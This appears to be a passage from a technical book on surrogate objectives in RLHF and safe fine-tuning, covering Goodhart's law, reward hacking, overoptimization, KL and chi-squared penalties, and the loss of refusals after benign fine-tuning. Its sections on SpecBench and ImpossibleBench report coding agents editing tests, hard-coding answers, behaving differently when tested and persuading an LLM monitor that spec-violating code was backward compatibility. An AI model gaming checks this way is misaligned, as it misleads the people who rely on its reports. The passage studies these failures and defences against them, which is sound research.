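A check of the reward model before fine-tuning would have found little wrong, because the correlation between score and quality is 0.82 on the starting model's own outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem that good predictions on the outputs used to train a reward model do not guarantee good predictions on the outputs of the optimized policy.

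This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four versions in 2018. In the regressional version, optimization selects for noise, as in the first table. In the extremal version, optimization reaches unusual outputs for which the measure no longer tracks quality. In the causal version, the measure correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, safe answers may tend to be short, but shortening a harmful answer doesn't make it safe. In the adversarial version, an agent manipulates the measure for its own ends.

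### When can nobody game a surrogate reward?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a surrogate reward can never lower the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the surrogate and lower the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A surrogate that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A surrogate that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choice of rooms is fixed rather than random. When this surrogate scores one set of rooms above another, the gap is at least 1. The kitchen it ignores is worth only 1, so the higher-scoring set is never worth less to the owner.

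The second surrogate fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on the surrogate and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the surrogate and is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

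The proof is short if a policy may choose at random between other policies before an episode. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions gives every value in between. Suppose another policy matches the mixture with a 30% chance of the best policy when scored by the surrogate, but matches the mixture with a 50% chance when scored by the true reward. The 40% mixture then scores higher than this policy under the surrogate and lower under the true reward, which would make the rewards hackable. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

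Considering only policies whose surrogate value is close to the best, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help. But a useful unhackable surrogate always exists for a finite list of policies.

The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low surrogate reward and an excellent true reward as evidence of hackability, although an optimizer is unlikely to reach such a policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, which covers only surrogates that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a surrogate is hackable if optimizing it gives a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. The three-answer example is also hackable under this definition, because full optimization would lower the mean quality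 from 0.74 to 0.4.

The theorem also concerns rankings, and a safety limit does not need a correct ranking. Suppose two policies have true costs of 1 and 2, and the surrogate assigns them costs of 4 and 3. The rewards built from these costs are hackable, but because the surrogate overstates both costs, any policy that meets a limit under the surrogate also meets it under the true cost. A conservative cost surrogate can therefore be safe as a constraint even though it would be a poor objective. However, a model fitted to labels is not guaranteed to overstate every cost.

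### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models in 2022. Collecting human ratings throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

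The gold score rose and then fell while the surrogate score kept rising, a pattern they named overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under best-of-n closely follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the earlier table.) The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and by twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with log d in place of the second d fits better.

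Larger reward models and more labels both gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. The gold model is itself a network, so the experiment shows how one network's scores diverge from another's. People may disagree with a reward model in other ways.

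Studies from 2026 found the same divergence with quite different kinds of scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. On a separate medical benchmark, the true score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the surrogate climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward gave separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. The agent could collect these points without finding the right answer. Its training reward reached about 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the permitted length of its responses did not prevent the collapse, so the book attributes it to the structure of the reward.

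True performance does not always rise before it falls. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model answered half of a small held-out set correctly after 15 training steps and a third of it after 45. Over the full run, its accuracy on 320 other held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

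### Costs with the right order and the wrong average

A learned cost can rank every output correctly and still fail when used to limit average cost. Methods that learn from comparisons, such as Safe RLHF, usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a preference is the sigmoid of the difference between two scores. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that this model underestimates average cost when costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few episodes have far higher costs than the rest. Costs in robotics are often heavy-tailed because one collision tends to lead to more.

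Suppose the true limit on mean cost is 20. Nineteen episodes cost 10 each, and one, with a collision, costs 500. The mean is 34.5, so the policy violates the limit. A learned cost model that sets the limit at zero might give −5 to each safe episode and +5 to the collision. The model gets every comparison and every safety label right, but the policy passes because its mean learned cost is −4.5, which is below zero.

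Training does little to correct this, because the model already predicts with 99.995% confidence that people will prefer a safe episode to the collision. Raising the collision's cost to 480, its true distance from the limit, could increase that confidence by at most 0.005 percentage points.

Li and colleagues add a "dead zone" of width δ to the loss. For an episode that people label unsafe, the usual loss depends on σ(C), where C is the episode's learned cost. Theirs depends on σ(C − δ), which pushes the learned costs of unsafe episodes higher. They tested it on six simulated robot tasks with five runs each. The table gives the true mean cost after training for each method, including one that had access to the true costs.

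| Task | Limit | True costs known | Bradley–Terry | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

The standard model's average exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, and the dead-zone model's average exceeded it on none. However, the Push average was only 0.14 below the limit, with a spread of ±3.13, so at least one of the five runs must have exceeded it.

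Whether the method recovers the true tail of the cost distribution is less clear. Li and colleagues assume error-free labels, but even these show only the order of the episodes and which of them are unsafe, not whether the collision had a cost of 50 or 500. The theorem proves that the dead zone raises the costs of unsafe episodes, but not that it raises them by the right amount. In their tests, a δ of 1 worked best, while 2 made the policy overcautious. During policy training, the algorithm adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labeled share, but that share doesn't measure severity. A designer with heavy-tailed costs would need some severity labels, or could instead limit the share of unsafe episodes, which the existing labels show.

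### Stopping each reward at its proxy point

Another response is to accept that a learned reward is a useful surrogate only up to a certain value, and to stop raising it there. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls this value the proxy point, beyond which raising the surrogate lowers true performance.

They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the reply's wording overlapped with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking or informing. To find the proxy points, they optimized each reward separately and noted the reward value at which the evaluation score peaked. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best values changed when both were considered together, so they fitted a surface to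 the evaluation scores from all the runs and used its highest point.

Training then treats these values as constraints. One version keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Each reward's weight is a Lagrange multiplier, which in this version can turn negative when the reward is too high. Moskovitz and colleagues report better evaluation scores with their constrained methods and describe a way to search for the proxy points within a single run.

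"True performance" here was the average of several other automatic measures of text, not human judgment. In a real system, finding a proxy point would require human ratings at many stages of training. The result may not carry over to another training method. In Gao and colleagues' plots of gold score against surrogate score, for example, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n. A cap on a reward limits only its average, so individual outputs can still score well for the wrong reasons.

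### Tests in place of correct code

Programmers rarely prove that code is correct. They run tests, each of which checks the program's output for a particular input. If the tests are right, a test suite is a permissive surrogate for correctness.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how many requirements a set of tests misses. Coding agents built 30 systems from written specifications, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, 59 per task on average. The researchers withheld other tests that combine the same features, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both together. A reference program passes all the tests, so every task is possible.

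Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied. With Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The largest difference was 21 points on systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points on some systems over 25,000 lines. The difference was smaller for stronger models but never zero, and letting the agents work longer did not reliably help.

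The difference measures how far the tests overstate quality, whatever the cause. Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking, and some of it clearly was. One program, for example, stored answers to the visible tests instead of computing them. But an honest programmer who got each feature working and failed to connect them would produce the same numbers.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates exploitation by taking tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version changes one expected output, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. No program can satisfy both the specification and the changed tests, so an agent that passes must have violated the specification. The instructions tell agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and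 explain if a test is wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, which consists of real repairs to large programs. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which consists of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that behaved differently when a test was running. More capable models generally cheated more often, the opposite of the trend in SpecBench. The two results are compatible because more capable agents are better at finding honest solutions where they exist and at cheating where they don't.

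These rates apply when a test is wrong and don't measure how often agents exploit tests in ordinary work. Newer models still exploit wrong tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports rates of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a different set of impossible coding problems. An instruction not to exploit the tests lowered the rates to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

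### How far better labels and tests help

Developers can reduce these faults by improving the surrogates with more labels and better tests. For labels, it also matters how quickly the faults shrink as more are collected.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score at each reward model's best stopping point grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, fitted badly.

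They also derive a ceiling that applies to any method of learning from M comparisons. If the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is at most

σ · √(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%. Doubling the ceiling for 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion. The model is very simple, since it assumes that knowing one answer's reward reveals nothing about another's, but its prediction fits the experiments well.

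New labels may help more if they cover the outputs that the optimized policy produces. In Li and colleagues' experiments, when the cost model was trained only before policy training, the true cost reached 22.7 on Goal, where the limit was 20. Adding small batches of labels on the policy's own episodes reduced it to 18.5. On Push, the same change reduced the true cost from 37.5 to 34.9, just under that task's limit. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimization, though each round brings a smaller gain.

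Developers can also make the learned score pessimistic where it is uncertain, but this may reduce real improvement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a benchmark in which a standard method that optimizes for the worst case reached a lower peak true reward than ordinary PPO.

Restricting access to tests can work better than adding more of them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, exploitation fell almost to zero, but the agents also legitimately solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped agents from changing the tests, though they could still write code to fit them.

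Some models' rates also fell sharply when they had an acceptable way to fail, which was to end a task by flagging it for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Changing only the wording of the instructions lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, but o3 still passed 33% of them under the strictest wording.

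A second language model can read the agent's work and look for exploitation. Zhong and colleagues tested monitors that caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on the large programs. One agent justified code that contradicted its task by calling it backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation. A monitor's verdict is another learned score, so a developer who trained agents to satisfy it would again be optimizing a surrogate.

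## Does staying close to the starting model keep a fine-tuned model safe?

Most methods for fine-tuning language models with a learned reward penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Developers hope this will preserve the starting model's safe behaviour, such as its refusals, and keep outputs similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable. Closeness is therefore a surrogate for two different requirements. It is usually measured by KL divergence, which is an average, so a harmful output can become far more common without changing the measure much.

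### What a small KL divergence permits

The KL penalty is popular partly because it is easy to estimate. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so a developer can sample a response from the fine-tuned model, compute its log-probability under that model, and subtract its log-probability under the starting model. The average difference over many responses estimates the KL divergence. This requires no human labels, and reinforcement learning already generates the responses.

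Suppose the starting model gives a certain harmful answer with probability one in a billion, and the fine-tuned model gives it with probability 0.001. If nothing else changes, the divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻⁹) + 0.999 · log(0.999/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 0.0138 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.013 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The harmful answer is now a million times more frequent. By comparison, sampling two answers and keeping the better one, which few developers would consider a drastic change, can move a model by 0.19 nats. A limit of 10 nats would allow the harmful answer about 52% of the time.

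Averaging over prompts also hides large changes on rare prompts. Suppose one training prompt in a thousand is dangerous, and the starting model refuses it 99.9% of the time. If a fine-tuned model always complies with that prompt but behaves as before on the others, it diverges from the starting model by 6.9 nats on that prompt but by only 0.007 nats on average.

According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), if the starting model already behaves exactly as intended on safety prompts, the safety lost in fine-tuning equals the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned model on those prompts, with the starting model as the first argument. The usual penalty reverses that order and is computed on the training prompts. If those are all mathematics problems, the penalty does not directly measure changes in refusals.

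### Rewards with heavy tails

A KL penalty can also fail to keep the measured reward in line with true quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the measured reward as true quality plus an error, and study the case where the error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Very large errors are then rare, but more likely than they would be with an exponential tail.

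Suppose the starting model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. Its average reward is 1.5, and its reward exceeds 1,000 one time in a billion. Raising that probability to 0.001 doubles the average reward to 3 and gives a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the starting model, as in the calculation above. A policy can reach the same average with less divergence by making even higher rewards more likely. The starting model's reward exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and raising that to one in a million also doubles the average, with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats.

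This doesn't work with a light-tailed reward. If the starting model's reward exceeds x with probability e^(−x), raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 to 0.001 requires a KL divergence of 0.99 nats from that model. For higher thresholds t, raising the probability to 1/t requires almost exactly 1 nat.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies end up producing text no better than the starting model's, so the entire gain in reward comes from errors in the reward.

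The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. More encouragingly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

The doubtful assumption is that the reward model's errors are independent of quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on outputs within 1 unit of average quality, but none on the rest. The errors average zero and are light-tailed. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from near-average outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores can't raise average quality by more than about 1 unit. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains the overoptimization that Gao and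 colleagues measured.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, since a policy that used the best result 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the starting model and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

A designer can rule out this failure by capping the reward. A cap is reasonable when the reward scores the quality of an answer, but it can introduce a new error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a very large loss from growing.

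### A chi-squared penalty

Another remedy is to charge more for outputs that the starting model almost never gives. The chi-squared divergence of a policy π from the starting policy π₀ is

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1.

For the harmful answer whose probability rose from one in a billion to 0.001, the KL divergence is 0.013 but χ² is about 1,000. In the heavy-tailed example, aiming for rewards above a million instead of above 1,000 raises χ² from 1,000 to a million, so the strategy that keeps KL divergence small makes χ² large.

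*Correlated Proxies* uses this divergence to bound the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the surrogate and the true reward under the starting policy, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [surrogate gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

The surrogate equals r times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with that reward. The remainder has variance 1 − r², and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its mean can shift by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Subtracting the largest possible shift from the surrogate's gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

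With r = 0.8, a surrogate gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the policy moved further for the same surrogate gain, to χ² = 4, the bound would allow a loss of up to 0.25.

The theorem assumes that the policy never does anything the starting policy could not do. It also requires a value for r, which a designer can estimate only with some access to the true reward. And because the theorem bounds an average, a rare harm can still become much more likely. With a χ² of 1, the probability of an event can rise from one in a billion to about one in 32,000.

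For a system that acts over many steps, the theorem applies to the distribution of states and actions a policy visits (its occupancy measure). Comparing only the action probabilities in each state is easier, but small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step left patients with glucose far outside the healthy range.

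The table shows the median true reward in three of the paper's five test settings, with traffic and glucose in thousands. The traffic surrogate was average speed, and the policy with no penalty raised it by blocking motorway on-ramps. The chatbot answers in a single turn, so comparing its actions covers everything it does.

| Penalty | Traffic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −599 | 9.2 |
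| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.8 |
| χ², actions only | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.9 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −48.9 | – |
| χ², occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | – |
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.4 |

In the glucose task, penalizing divergence in occupancy instead of actions matters much more than using χ² instead of KL. For the chatbot, the gain from χ² is smaller than the spread between training runs with KL. These results also use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers identified using the true reward. A drawback of occupancy is that its divergence can't be computed directly, so the algorithm trains another network to estimate it, which adds one more learned surrogate.

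A later reply to Kwa and colleagues generalizes the chi-squared approach. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and higher orders penalize rare outputs more. For any order above 1, they prove that a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the rise in measured reward, if the tail shrinks at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, up to scaling. This covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/x³. (For that example χ² still works, because the reward has a finite variance.)

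The theorem limits how far the measured reward can inflate, but it doesn't show that true quality improves. Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavy artificially by raising a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while higher-order penalties gave a steadier relationship between the two scores. They too found that ordinary open reward models look light-tailed, so for now higher-order penalties protect against a failure that developers might meet later.

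### When the starting model is itself an approximation

All these penalties use the starting model as the standard of safe behaviour, but a language model only imitates the people who wrote its training data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a fine-tuned model can stay close to the imitation without staying close to how those people would behave.

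Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because the data can't rule it out. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

Cohen and colleagues prove, for an idealized imitator, that this gap is largest in unfamiliar situations. If a short program can describe the reward and the unfamiliar situation, a policy can get nearly the maximum reward while staying within a small KL divergence of the imitator, no matter how safe the people it learned from were.

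They also trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. When its divergence from the original model was limited to 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, and further silence added almost none. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations as better 89% of the time, and 85% when the limit was 10 nats.

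Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence, not the average per token, which can make a limit sound strict. The 20-nat limit averages less than 0.08 nats per token. In longer conversations with the same total, the average was even lower, yet the teacher was silent at least as often.

One proposed solution is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person it imitates would give it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. In theory, a model that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

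### Safety lost to harmless training data

Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, according to several studies from 2026. Developers often fine-tune on ordinary tasks with no KL penalty because they expect the refusals to survive. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, tested models that initially answered almost no harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, some answered as many as 85.7% of the harmful requests. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a developer who tested only usefulness might not notice the damage.

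The knowledge behind the refusals seems to survive fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that the signal for refusing still rises through the network's layers, but the signal for complying now exceeds it. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in audio models, which still detected harmful requests after fine-tuning but refused fewer of them.

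Limiting how much of the network changes helps only partly. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems still weakened safety substantially, though less than training on harmful data did. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA reduced the early damage but protected less as the amount of data grew.

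Springer and colleagues offer an explanation for why fine-tuning on an unrelated task can interfere with refusals. Refusals seem to depend on a few directions in a space of billions of parameters. A random update would almost entirely miss these directions, but training updates can bend towards them.

Fine-tuning can change a model's refusals even when the initial gradient doesn't affect them. In a model with two parameters, let a improve the new task and s control refusals. Both start at zero, and training minimizes −a − γas, so the gradient at the start involves only a. After training for time t, a is about t. Because s changes at a rate of γa, it reaches about γt²/2. If the safety loss is λs²/2, it is then about λγ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by about 16.

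Their theorem gives this fourth-power growth for early training under conditions including a starting model that is optimal for safety and a task whose curvature couples it to refusals, as γ does here. Guo and colleagues' measurements partly fit the theory. They confirmed that safety depends on fewer directions than general knowledge does, but found that safety training made the model less sensitive along those directions in most layers, and that harmless fine-tuning then increased that sensitivity in the last layers.

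### Restricting the updates

If a few directions matter, a designer can try to keep training from changing the model along them. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* to preserve general ability while training for safety. The same algebra could instead preserve refusals while a model learns something else.

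A layer with weight matrix W turns its inputs into outputs by multiplication. Niu and colleagues run 1,000 general-knowledge, mathematics and coding examples through the starting model and collect a layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK,

and the layer's outputs on those examples stay the same. For instance, if the third coordinate of every collected input is zero, training can freely change the weights that multiply it. The method, NSPO, finds all such unused directions and removes the rest of each gradient before updating the weights.

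The projected gradient still improves safety to first order, because its inner product with the full gradient is its own squared length, which can't be negative. The theorem therefore guarantees progress if the step is small enough, but it doesn't give a threshold.

If the projection were exact, the protection would last for any number of steps, because a sum of updates that each leave WK unchanged also leaves it unchanged. But few directions are completely unused, so NSPO allows updates along directions in which KKᵀ has an eigenvalue below 0.0005. Moving the weights a total distance s along a direction with eigenvalue e produces a squared change of s²e in the collected outputs. At the threshold, this is 0.0005 for s = 1 but 5 for s = 100, so errors that are negligible in one step can add up. Optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient separately, such as Adam, can also push a projected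 update back into the protected directions. The projection doesn't protect the model's behavior on inputs unlike the 1,000 examples.

Springer and colleagues object more broadly that projections and similar defenses address only the model's initial state. Their fourth-power theorem describes unrestricted training, so it does not directly apply to a method that blocks the sensitive directions throughout training. But the sensitive directions can change as the model trains, and a projection computed at the start would not account for that change.

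On HarmBench, NSPO cut the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered from 7.5% to 0.2%, and the share that Qwen2.5 7B answered from 13.8% to 0.5%. Llama did less well on SORRY-Bench, where it still answered 17% of harmful requests, down from 34%. Its score on school mathematics rose from 75.4% to 76.4%, and its largest loss on seven tests of general ability was about 3 percentage points.

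Niu and colleagues also trained models with the same algorithm but without NSPO's projection. Models trained with a KL penalty kept their general ability but gained much less safety, while those trained without one became safe but lost general ability. Keeping a model close to the starting model preserves whatever the starting model does, including its harmful answers. NSPO changed the parameters more than either alternative, so the size of the change is a poor guide to what a model has lost.

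### A region where every policy is safe

Anisimov and colleagues' SafeAdapt method relies on a safety certificate instead of closeness to the starting model. It lets a policy that is safe on one task learn another without losing safety on the first.

If a state has M safe actions, their total probability must exceed M/(M + 1) to guarantee that the most likely action is safe. A simple majority is not enough. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities of 0.31 each and two unsafe ones have 0.36 and 0.02. The safe actions total 0.62, but the most likely action is unsafe. The total is below the threshold of 2/3, so the surrogate correctly rejects this policy. SafeAdapt uses a single threshold for every state, based on the largest M, which is stricter than necessary for states with fewer safe actions.

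The method then looks for a box in parameter space, with a separate range for each parameter, in which every policy passes. It uses interval bound propagation, the same crude bound as in certified training, but with intervals for the weights instead of the pixels. It makes the box as large as it can while keeping the lower bound on the surrogate above the threshold in every state with an unsafe action. Training on the new task can use any gradient method that moves parameters back into their ranges after every step. Small errors can't accumulate as they can in NSPO, because the certificate covers every point in the box, not just a direction from the starting point.

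Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with ordinary fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for the first task. They trained the policies on a new layout of Frozen Lake, then tested them again on the old one. Averaged over ten seeds, the policies avoided every hole in 10% of runs with ordinary fine-tuning, 60% with EWC and 100% with SafeAdapt. All three methods mastered the new layout, though SafeAdapt did slightly worse than the others on the new task in the largest grid, 8 by 8.

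The certificate depends on conditions that a small grid world meets easily. Someone must label every unsafe action in a finite list of states, and the original policy must already pass the test. The policy must also always take its top choice. If it sampled its actions, as chatbots usually do, and had barely passed the 2/3 threshold, it would choose an unsafe action almost a third of the time. Interval bounds also loosen as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box.

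## What can be proved about the gap between surrogate and specification?

SafeAdapt's guarantee still holds after further training because it covers every policy the optimizer could pick from the certified region. The most basic theorem about surrogates similarly covers every solution that training can reach. Let g(θ) ≤ 0 be the true constraint and g̃ the surrogate for g. If g̃ never understates g by more than ε at any of these solutions, then requiring g̃(θ) ≤ −ε guarantees g(θ) ≤ 0, because g is at most g̃ + ε.

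Suppose a specification allows at most 5% of a model's outputs to be unsafe, and the surrogate is always within one percentage point of the true unsafe rate. Keeping the surrogate at or below 4% then ensures that the model satisfies the specification.

A small average error gives no such guarantee. Suppose training chooses among 1,000 models. The surrogate is exact for 990 of them, but it gives the other ten an unsafe rate of 4% when their true rate is 24%. Its average error is 0.2 points, so the designer lowers the limit from 5% to 4.8%, and all ten still pass. The designer needs a limit because models that ignore safety are often more useful. If these ten are the most useful models that pass, training returns one of them, and the designer deploys a model with a true unsafe rate of 24%.

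Some surrogates have a bound on their largest error. Log-sum-exp exceeds the true maximum by at most (log n)/p on every input. The theorem behind Constrained Policy Optimization covers every policy in the trust region, though its bound is usually too loose to use as a margin. Nobody has such a bound for a learned cost model, because people have labeled only a tiny share of the outputs that training can reach.

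### What a margin costs

The surrogate in the 5% example can also overstate the true rate, so a model with a true rate of 3.5% may score 4.5% and fail the tightened limit of 4%. Only models with a true rate of 3% or less are certain to pass.

We can bound the resulting loss by mixing two models. Suppose the best model that the specification allows has a true rate of 5% and a surrogate rate of 6%, while a model that refuses every prompt has a rate of 0% on both. If the designer answers a random two thirds of prompts with the best model and refuses the rest, the surrogate rate is 4%, which meets the tightened limit. The designer therefore loses at most a third of the best model's advantage over always refusing. If the surrogate is accurate to 0.1 percentage points, the same calculation gives a loss of at most 4% of that advantage.

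Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Multinomial Subset Routing with Sum-Max Rewards and Operational Constraints*, prove a general bound on this gap. Suppose the best solution the specification allows exceeds the surrogate's limits by δ, and some reference solution meets those limits with σ to spare. Optimizing under the surrogate then loses at most a fraction δ/(σ + δ) of the best solution's reward advantage over the reference. The proof requires that blending two solutions never gives less than the average of their rewards. Random mixtures of models meet this condition, but averaging the parameters of two neural networks generally does not.

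One example is a system that sends each task to a small team of experts. It draws an expert M times, choosing expert i with probability qᵢ each time. Expert i therefore joins the team with probability 1 − (1 − qᵢ)^M, which is between qᵢ and M·qᵢ. To keep the expert's workload within a limit u, the designer can use the upper bound as a linear surrogate and require M·qᵢ ≤ u. With three draws and a limit of 50% of tasks, qᵢ can be at most 1/6, so the expert works on at most about 42% of tasks.

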